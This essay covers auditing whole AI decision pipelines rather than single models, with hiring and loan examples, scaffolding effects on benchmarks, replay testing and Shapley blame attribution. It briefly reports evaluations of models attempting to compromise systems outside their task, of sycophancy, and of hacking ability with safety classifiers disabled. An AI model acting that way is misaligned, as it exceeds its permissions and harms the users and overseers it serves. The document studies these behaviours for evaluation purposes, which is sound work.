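Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit limited to the model's output would have cleared the system, because the overall hiring figures are nearly equal. But nobody carried out that audit, and the hiring figures reflect the choices of analysts and employers as well as TalentClue's output. Auditing the software itself would have required comparing the people it returned with those it left out, and no record of the second group exists. Galdón-Clavell's comparison is good evidence that totals can hide disparities, but weaker evidence about how testing a model differs from testing a pipeline.

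The results by sector are more useful for that purpose. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted, an impact ratio of about 0.46. Analysts choose the shortlist after the software returns its matches, so a test of the software would have missed this drop. Women's share also fell significantly in three other sectors, rose in healthcare, and did not change significantly in the remaining fifteen.

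### What auditors can see and what they measure

The Barcelona auditors had years of records but could not run their own searches on TalentClue. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, the ability to submit inputs and see outputs without seeing the code. An auditor could then submit two profiles that differ only in sex. If one ranked lower, the software would be the only possible cause, whereas a disparity in the agency's records could also come from the analysts or the vacancies.

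Black-box access protects trade secrets and works on any kind of software, including a matching rule. But the result depends on where in the pipeline the auditor submits the inputs. An auditor who can test only a vendor's credit score would miss a knockout rule that the bank applies earlier. Submitting test applications through the bank's own form would reveal the rule's effect, though not necessarily which layer caused the refusal.

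Cen and Alur also compare an audit to a statistical test, in which the starting assumption resembles a legal presumption. Missing records help the firm if an auditor has to prove that a pipeline discriminates, but hurt the firm if it has to prove that the pipeline does not. Barcelona Activa could not have proved much about whether stages 3 to 5 discriminated.

Audits in general have similar problems. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, surveyed 341 AI audits, and Galdón-Clavell reports that they found recurring limits on scope, organisational context and access for the people affected. Their survey also covers audits outside universities that had real consequences, including one that, according to *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025), ended with the UK's data protection regulator fining TikTok for misusing children's data. Birhane, Steed and colleagues also warn of "audit-washing",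 where a firm uses an audit to look accountable without being so. A firm could use an audit of one fair layer this way even if every number in it were correct.

Researchers have mostly designed measures for models and their outputs. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collects 791 measures of ethical qualities such as fairness and privacy from 257 academic papers. Of these, 57.3% apply to a model, 42.6% to its output, 25.4% to people's interaction with the output and 16.2% to the data. The percentages overlap because some measures are counted more than once. Very few cover a whole system, and most of those are about energy use or emissions.

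These percentages count the measures that researchers have proposed, not how often anyone uses them. They also understate what existing measures can do, since an auditor can apply the impact ratio to a whole pipeline without a new formula.

Rismani and colleagues also found that only 26.9% of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. They found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users later experienced. A developer can therefore improve a model's fairness score without any evidence that applicants will be better off. The search for papers ended in early 2024, before most work on agents.

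### What a system card describes

AI laboratories publish evaluation results for their language models in documents called system cards. In many of the tests, the evaluator sends the model a question, with no tools or other scaffolding, and scores the answer. Gringras (2026) notes in *Safety Under Scaffolding* that the common safety benchmarks in system cards work this way. To test a model as an agent, the laboratory has to add tools and a loop that runs them, and it normally chooses or builds this scaffolding itself.

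A company that builds on the model runs it in a different set-up from the one the laboratory tested. For the invented bank's customer-service agent, the laboratory may have tested the model on coding tasks in an isolated computer, with a short system prompt and permission to run any command. The bank runs the model with a long prompt about lending policy, its own policy manual and permission to correct one field in an applicant's file. The bank's set-up is safer in some ways because the agent can do less, but riskier in others because the laboratory never tested the bank's prompt or the quality of its manual.

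### How much scaffolding changes performance

To measure the effect of scaffolding, researchers keep the model and the tasks the same and change everything around the model. In the best-known collection of such tests, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. On a benchmark of real software bugs, scaffolding designed for coding did better than general-purpose scaffolding in 11 of 12 comparisons.

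Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report the size of some of these gaps from the leaderboard in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 68% of the bugs with the specialised scaffolding and 34% with the general one. GPT-5 fixed 46% and 12%. The benchmark has only 50 tasks, so each drop of 34 points means 17 fewer bugs fixed. Claude led by 22 points in both tests, so a buyer could have used either one to choose the better model, but could have misjudged how many bugs an agent would fix by a factor of two or more.

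Scaffolding can also change how models rank. Kapoor and colleagues tested two kinds of scaffolding for navigating websites and found that Claude models did better with one and OpenAI's models with the other. A leaderboard that used only one kind would have favoured one company's models.

Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that, for long tasks and models of similar strength, scaffolding often matters more than the choice of model. On another coding benchmark, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% with the same standard scaffolding. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with that scaffolding and 55.4% in Claude Code, a gain about twice as large as the spread across the six models. However, some of their figures come from vendors. Anthropic also built Claude Code around its own models, so the gain may reflect a good fit between model and scaffolding more than the effect of scaffolding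 in general.

Small tests can exaggerate the effect of changing a model's scaffolding. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test in which changing only the scaffolding moved GPT-4o's score on customer-service tasks by up to 26.7 percentage points. The test had 15 tasks, so this was a difference of four tasks, and random variation between runs could account for about two of them.

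#### Reliable rankings of what?

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used the leaderboard's data to estimate how far its rankings can be trusted. Their measure of reliability runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. For models on one benchmark, it is:

Reliability = *M* / (*M* + *T*/*t* + *S*/*s* + *E*/(*t* × *s*))

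*M* is the variance due to lasting differences between models. *T* is the variance that arises because some models suit some tasks, and *S* is the variance that arises because some models suit some kinds of scaffolding. *E* is the remaining variance. The benchmark has *t* tasks and uses *s* kinds of scaffolding.

Suppose *M*, *T* and *S* are all 1 and *E* is 3.3. With 50 tasks and two kinds of scaffolding, the reliability is 0.64. An unlimited number of tasks would raise it only to 0.67, because *S*/*s* stays at 0.5. Keeping the 50 tasks and using six kinds of scaffolding would raise it to 0.83.

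The real data follow the same pattern. Across nine benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimated the reliability of rankings at 0.935 to 0.994 for combinations of model and scaffolding, and at 0.148 to 0.841 for models alone. The lowest figure, 0.148, comes from the website benchmark, which has 300 tasks. Adding infinitely many more tasks would raise it only to 0.153. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had just two or three kinds of scaffolding.

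They also found that changing the scaffolding can change which tasks an agent solves without changing how many. For example, the bank's payslip reader might misread 2% of payslips with either of two prompts but fail on different employers' layouts, so the bank would wrongly refuse different applicants depending on which prompt it used.

Scaffolding can even invalidate a test. Kapoor and colleagues found that the prompt of one widely used customer-service agent contained examples from the benchmark, so they had to discard its results. In another test, the benchmark's instructions were to return a blank if the agent could not find an answer, but the scaffolding's instructions were to return some text and mark it as "false". Some models returned an explanation of why they had no answer, which the software scored as a wrong answer. This is the same kind of faulty handoff as the blank income field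 that became zero, but inside the evaluation.

### Whether safety results carry over

Most of these studies measure how well an agent completes tasks. Gringras tested whether scaffolding also changes measured safety, using six leading models, four benchmarks and 60,112 scored answers. The benchmarks cover social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Each model answered directly and through three kinds of scaffolding.

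Two of the three setups made little difference on average. One had the model alternate between reasoning and action, and the other used several instances of the model. Each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, within the two-point margin Gringras had registered in advance as too small to matter. The third, called map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends them to separate instances and combines the replies. It lowered the share by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14.

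Much of the problem seems to come from how the questions were split up. Three of the four benchmarks were multiple-choice, and the splitting software usually dropped the answer options. The instances then answered an open question, and a final step had to turn their replies into a choice between options they had never received. In a separate experiment, changing from multiple-choice to open questions moved safety scores by about 5 to 20 points even without map-reduce. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because software marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open ones. A drop in a safety score may therefore reflect a change in the test rather than a less safe model.

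The averages also don't show that the same scaffolding can have opposite effects on different models. On sycophancy, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A company that read only the average could easily expect the wrong change for its own model. However, the choice of scaffolding explained only 0.5% of the variation in results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark, which is a fair argument for relying on ordinary model tests. The researchers built the study's software with help from Opus 4.6, which they also tested, so a replication with different software would be useful.

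*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes preliminary experiments in which OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise computer systems outside its task. The rate could be more than 100 times lower with OpenAI's production scaffolding and system prompt than with its research set-up. This result comes from one evaluation by the model's own developer, so the same reduction cannot be assumed elsewhere. A company that writes its own prompt and scaffolding also cannot tell from this result which of the two rates to expect.

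### What agent developers disclose

Buyers of agents rarely have public test results for the product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of December 31, 2025. Only four had a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers disclosed no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30, and there was no information on outside testing for 23. Developers reported capability benchmark results for nine agents, often without matching safety results.

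The index relies on public information, so some companies may have run tests without publishing them. All the developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four sent substantive comments. The index also leaves out agents built for a single field, so it doesn't show what lenders or insurers disclose.

Nearly all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which do have system cards. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents about the model alone may falsely reassure buyers and regulators. They give the example of HubSpot's Breeze, which business customers use to build agents by filling in prompt templates. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use, and its customers cannot inspect the underlying model. Each could reasonably assume that someone else had tested the combined system.

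### Models or systems?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against relying on model tests in a 2024 essay, *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*. One of their examples is a phishing email. The text can be an ordinary message asking someone to open an attachment, and the harm comes from the attachment, which the model never receives. Training the model to refuse to write such messages would also stop it from writing legitimate emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences belong mostly outside the model, such as in email filters.

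The argument applies even more clearly to accidents in a hybrid pipeline where the language model made no error, such as the refusal caused by an unread payslip. Rismani and colleagues make the same point using safety engineering, which treats safety as a result of how technical parts, people and organisations interact.

The best argument for testing a model without its safeguards concerns dangerous capabilities. If a model can find and exploit unknown security flaws, anyone with enough access can write new scaffolding to use that ability. One successful attack under any scaffolding proves that the capability exists, but a failed attack may only reflect poor scaffolding. To find the worst case, evaluators should therefore use the strongest tools available and remove the safeguards. In an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI switched off the classifiers that normally block high-risk requests.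 Testing the finished product would have shown how well the classifiers worked, but not what someone who got around them could do.

Model tests are also efficient. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that because deployers rely on a handful of models, evaluators can concentrate on those few. A laboratory can find a flaw once and fix it for thousands of deployers, most of whom could not have found it themselves.

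Harmful tendencies are harder to evaluate than capabilities because they can depend heavily on the prompt. Suppose a model attempts something forbidden in 1% of runs in a research set-up and 0.01% of runs in production. A test of 1,000 runs would find about ten attempts in the first setting and probably none in the second. Researchers need the higher rate to study the problem, but a bank that took 1% as a forecast for its own agent would overestimate the rate a hundredfold.

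Neither kind of test can replace the other. The bank might learn from a system card that a model is good at finding security flaws, which is a reason to restrict the model's permissions. But the bank has to test its own prompt, manual and software together to find out whether the customer-service agent quotes the current income limit. Hardy and colleagues found high reliability for complete combinations, which suggests that a bank comparing two finished set-ups on enough of its own tasks would get a dependable ranking, though the ranking may no longer hold once somebody edits the prompt.

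## Testing a whole pipeline and tracing a failure to its source

A bank can test its whole pipeline with fairly simple methods if it has kept the right records. The work has five steps:

1. List every part that can change a decision. This includes each rule, cut-off, prompt, tool permission and model version, with its owner and the dates when it was in use.
2. Record what enters and leaves each stage in every case.
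3. Calculate each group's pass rate at every stage and over the whole pipeline, counting everyone who applied.
4. Replay past cases with one part changed, and see which decisions change.
5. Repeat the tests whenever a part changes.

The first version of the list will probably be incomplete. A rule that sets income to zero when the system can't read it could easily be in data-cleaning code, where nobody thinks of it as credit policy. Staff can find such rules by following a few dozen real applications from the application form to the decision letter and looking for the cause each time a value changes.

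Pass rates mean little if the data omit people who left early, as happened with the search software in Barcelona. People who give up need to be counted separately. If 4% of group A and 11% of group B abandon their applications when the bank asks for a second payslip, comparing only approvals and refusals would not reveal the difference.

### The decision record

The table shows a minimum record for one case, that of the applicant whose payslip the language model could not read.

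| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Case number, date and source | Application 20417, March 3, website |
| Version of every part in use | Reader prompt 14, language model of January 9, rules 31, score 6, cut-offs 9 |
| Original documents and data | Payslip image, credit file as of March 3 |
| Input and output of each stage | Payslip → blank, blank → 0, income of 0 → score of 480 |
| The language model's full input, settings and answers, including discarded ones | One call, no retries |
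| Rule or cut-off that ended the case | Hard cut-off of 500 |
| Human actions, with reasons and time spent | None |
| Decision and reasons sent | Refused, insufficient income |
| Later events | Complaint on March 10 |

The fourth row shows the faulty handoff, but a lender's records could be quite thorough and still omit it. For example, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's settlement with Earnest requires the company to keep records that include each application's inputs, which it defines as the features that a model considers and uses. Records that follow this definition could list an income of zero without showing that the income had been blank before.

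Inputs also matter for tracing failures in pipelines made of language models. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected full records of 220 failures in three agent systems and had a language model look for the step where each one went wrong. It found the right step in 30% of cases with the full records, 19% without the inputs to each step, and 17% when the prompts, tool lists and system design were also removed.

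### Replaying a case

The first replay should change nothing, to check that the replay itself works. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 simulated tasks partway through and restored each one five times. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 tasks when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 tasks when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool failed. Once they saved that too, every copy matched the original.

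The final grades matched throughout, so checking only the final results would have missed the problem. To replay a decision faithfully, the bank needs the application date, and the credit file and policy manual as they were on that date.

Language models add a difficulty because they can answer the same input differently, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make their output most predictable. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran coding agents 60,000 times for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) and found that one agent's score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between identical runs. If the payslip reader gets the income right after someone edits its prompt, the old prompt might also have worked on a second try.

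The remedy is to rerun both versions many times. If the old prompt produces a blank with probability *p*₁ and the new one with probability *p*₂, the number of runs needed for each prompt is about:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The figure 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the new prompt cuts blanks on a difficult payslip from 30% to 10%, the bank needs 59 runs of each prompt to detect the change. To detect a fall from 2% to 1%, it needs about 2,300 of each. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) provides a formula for tests that run both versions on the same set of cases. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that it takes about 9 full runs to detect a 2-point change in an agent's score on a whole benchmark, and 36 to detect a 1-point change.

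When an agent takes many steps, redoing an early one also redoes everything after it, so a harmless early step can seem to affect the outcome. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) therefore looks for the last step where a new attempt still changes the outcome.

### Dividing the blame

The refusal caused by the blank payslip needed three parts:

- The reader returned a blank. If it had returned $4,000, the score would have been 648.
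- A rule turned the blank into zero. If it had sent blanks to an underwriter, the underwriter would have read the payslip.
- The hard cut-off refused the application automatically. If low scores had gone to an underwriter, the underwriter would have read the payslip then.

If the underwriter would have approved the loan, removing any one of the three parts prevents all the harm. A test that removes one part at a time therefore attributes 100% of the harm to each, or 300% in total. Each of the three teams can truthfully say that the refusal would not have happened without the other two teams' parts.

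The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides a joint result so that the shares add up to the total. Start with a pipeline in which every part is repaired, then put the faulty parts back one at a time. Each part gets the harm that appears when it goes in, averaged over all possible orders. For part *i* out of *n*, the share is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ v(S ∪ {*i*}) − v(S) ]

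The sum covers every set S of faulty parts that does not include *i*. |S| is the number of parts in S, and v(S) is the harm when only those parts are faulty. In the payslip case, v is 1 when all three parts are faulty and 0 otherwise. The last bracket is therefore 1 only when S contains both of the other parts, and that term's weight is 2! × 0! / 3!, or one third. Counting the six possible orders of adding the faulty parts gives the same answer, because the harm appears when the last part is added and each part is last in two of the orders.

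Shah checked an estimate of this kind on a simulated run in which harm occurred only if two particular steps out of three went wrong. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for those two steps and about zero for the irrelevant one. They summed to 0.909, compared with an exact value of 0.91.

Removing one part at a time has the opposite fault when either of two parts is enough to produce the result, because it identifies neither as a cause. Suppose the lender also had a minimum-income rule. An income of zero would fail both that rule and the cut-off, so the application would still be rejected if only one of them were removed.

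| Part | Removal test | Shapley share | Removal test with income rule | Shapley share with income rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank from the reader | 100% | 1/3 | 100% | 5/12 |
| Rule that turns blanks into zero | 100% | 1/3 | 100% | 5/12 |
| Hard cut-off | 100% | 1/3 | 0% | 1/12 |
| Minimum-income rule | – | – | 0% | 1/12 |

*CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) found that such interactions were common in a simulation of payment software. In 27.8% of the episodes where lost, late or otherwise faulty messages caused a loss, the effects of repairing each fault alone did not add up to the total. The decision-makers were fixed programs, so the rate may be quite different for agents that use language models.

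Sharma also shows that when a part is missing from the list, its failures can be blamed on other parts. A method that could change only the agent's decisions attributed to the agent $114,383 of losses that faulty messages had caused. Similarly, if the bank's list omitted the rule about blanks, the reader and the cut-off would each get half the blame.

#### Causal shares and responsibility

A component that accounts for one third of the cause of a failure does not therefore carry one third of the fault. The reader and the rule both worked as intended. The person most at fault may be a manager outside the pipeline, who connected the new reader to the old software without checking what a blank meant.

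The shares also depend on how the pipeline is divided. If the score and the cut-off count as separate parts, each of the four parts gets a quarter, and those two together now account for half the harm, even though the refusal is the same. It would be odd if the bank could reduce a vendor's responsibility by listing its own software in more detail.

People assign responsibility by role as well as by cause. Chen and colleagues label a checker's step the decisive failure when the checker was supposed to catch an earlier error and missed it. The law usually holds the firm responsible first. In the Earnest settlement, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office allows the company to hire an outside reviewer but keeps it "fully responsible" for compliance, and bars it from letting agents acting on its behalf do what it may not do itself.

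A bank that only wants to stop the fault from recurring can look for the smallest set of repairs that prevents the harm, without calculating the shares. This search took Sharma an average of 2.3 replays per episode, compared with 280.1 for the Shapley method. For the payslip, any one of the three repairs is enough. Changing the rule about blanks is probably the best choice, because the new rule would also catch blanks from other sources.

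### How well language models find the faulty step

An agent may take dozens of steps, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that it can fail silently where an ordinary program would stop with an error. Reading the logs takes a long time, so researchers have tried using language models to find the cause of a failure from them, a task called automated failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first widely used test, Who&When, built from failures in 127 multi-agent systems. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tried newer models on it.

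| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, May 2025, best results | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, April 2026, full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| The same, with replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Zheng and colleagues, October 2026, Claude Opus 5, logs of about 9 steps | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| The same, logs of about 29 steps | 82.1% | 35.7% |

Accuracy has clearly improved, although the rows cover different sets of failures. The percentages for the longest logs are consistent with a test of only 28 failures, in which case each failure accounts for 3.6 percentage points.

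Experts can disagree about which step caused a failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who independently labelled 289 logs disagreed about the faulty step in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might blame an agent for writing code before searching the web, while another considers that a reasonable approach. Some of the answers counted as the models' errors are therefore ones that a competent engineer would accept.

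High scores can be misleading too. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that on one set of failures, always naming the last step was right 96% of the time. *ReCast* (2026) describes another collection, Who&When Pro, whose makers created 12,326 failures by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the cases that then failed. This makes the cause much more certain, but the insertion can leave traces. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that in one of the systems the agent's written reasoning nearly always stopped at the inserted error. Models trained on these cases scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers added reasoning after the error.

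*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests whether a diagnosis works instead of relying on labels. A model reads a failed run in a simulated back office and changes one action, and the original agent continues from there. The model's score is the success rate after the change minus the success rate when the agent's own action is replayed at the same step. The subtraction matters because replaying the agent's own action at a random step succeeded 27.7% of the time. Grok 4.7 scored highest of the 13 models, at 51.3 points, though its lead could be due to chance. For 5 of the 62 failures, no model found a repair.

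A model that is good at explaining failures may not be good at preventing them. On the same 62 runs, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it knew the run had failed and 30.6 when it had to step in during the run.

A bank could reasonably use a language model to suggest where a failure began, then confirm the suggestion by replay. Its loan pipeline should be easier to diagnose than these agents, since its steps run in a fixed order and only one of them varies from run to run.

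### Missing outcomes, vendors' secrets and unknown groups

A replay shows what the pipeline would have decided, but not whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Reviewers can run many tests without knowing this. For example, they can compare an extracted income with the payslip, check that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal, or check that a different font does not change the decision. But to find out whether the score is wrong about rejected applicants, the bank has to lend to some of them.

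Vendors may refuse to reveal how their models work, but the bank can still replay cases through a vendor's product if the contract provides for version numbers, notice of updates and continued access to old versions. Secrecy about intermediate steps is harder to overcome. Chen and colleagues examined the 184 failures in Who&When and concluded that in at least 21% of them, developers could not reliably find the cause from the agents' outputs alone.

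Comparing groups requires knowing who belongs to them. US lenders must collect race for mortgages but generally may not ask about it for personal loans. Lenders can estimate race from surnames and addresses, but mistakes in the estimates make disparities look smaller. Suppose a lender approves 50% of one group and 40% of another, a ratio of 0.80. If the groups are the same size and the estimate assigns 20% of each group to the other, the measured rates are 48% and 42%, and the ratio is 0.875. Lenders may also worry about the legal risk of using such data. Black and colleagues argue that developers take less risk by using group labels to compare finished models than by building the labels into a model.

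### Changing rules and prompts safely

A new sentence in a prompt needs the same controls as a new credit rule: a version number, a stated reason, a named approver, a replay of past cases before release, and a quick way to restore the old version. The replay can produce a list of every case whose decision would change.

Suppose the bank wants to send applications with a blank income to an underwriter instead of recording the income as zero. It replays last month's 10,000 applications with this change and finds 120 with blank incomes. In 85 of them, the blank had led to an automatic refusal that would now become a review. A credit manager can read all 85 files and check which groups the applicants belong to. If an edit meant only to tidy a prompt's wording changed 40 decisions, the manager would want an explanation before releasing it. Replaying the old version twice shows how many decisions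 change by chance.

A pipeline can change without anyone at the bank changing it, for example when a supplier updates a language model. Running the same 50 payslips through it every day would reveal many of these changes. Complaints are another good reason to test. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office lists credible employee complaints among the events that could trigger extra testing at Earnest.

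No bank can test every combination of changes, because 20 parts, each with an old and a new version, can be combined in more than a million ways. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five scaffolding components, and each further component would have doubled the work. When an agent that already had tools was given a step for reviewing its own answers, a small model's score on a question-answering test fell and a larger model's score rose by the same amount. However, adding up the five components' separate effects explained about 92% of the variation in the small model's results, so testing parts one at a time can reveal a lot.

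One compromise is to test each change alone and every pair of changes, which for 20 parts means 210 tests. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) uses this limit of two when searching for repairs. The limit works well for tracing the payslip failure, because one repair is enough. But testing only single changes and pairs would not have predicted the failure, because adding any one or two of the three faulty parts to a sound pipeline causes no harm. An end-to-end test with unusual payslips would have found the failure without trying combinations.

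### Is it worth the cost?

Suppose one call to the payslip reader costs two cents. Running 1,000 payslips 60 times costs $1,200, and doing this for every weekly prompt edit costs about $62,000 a year, excluding staff time. A national lender would hardly notice the expense, but a credit union that makes 50 loans a month could reasonably decide to stop editing the prompt or stop using the reader. Full records also cost money to store, and they contain pay and credit data that would be a target for thieves.

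These costs are a good reason to test each change in proportion to its consequences. A change to a knockout rule should get a full replay and a comparison of groups, because the rule can refuse thousands of people before any human sees their files. A few trial conversations are enough for a new greeting from the customer-service agent. In judging the consequences, the bank has to count those for applicants as well as its own losses.

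Testing in proportion can fail if the bank ranks the parts of its pipeline by how important they look. The bank might have ranked the rule about blanks near the bottom, as minor data cleaning. The rule would rank higher under the criteria in the OCC's framework for AI systems if the bank also applied them to ordinary rules.

If a bank has to cut back, it should cut the decision record last, because it can run a skipped test later on stored cases but cannot recover values that its software never saved. However, a detailed record also gives evidence to applicants who sue. The Wells Fargo applicants could not show a common reason for their denials, so a lender worried about lawsuits may prefer records that do not identify which layer was responsible, unless a regulator requires better ones.
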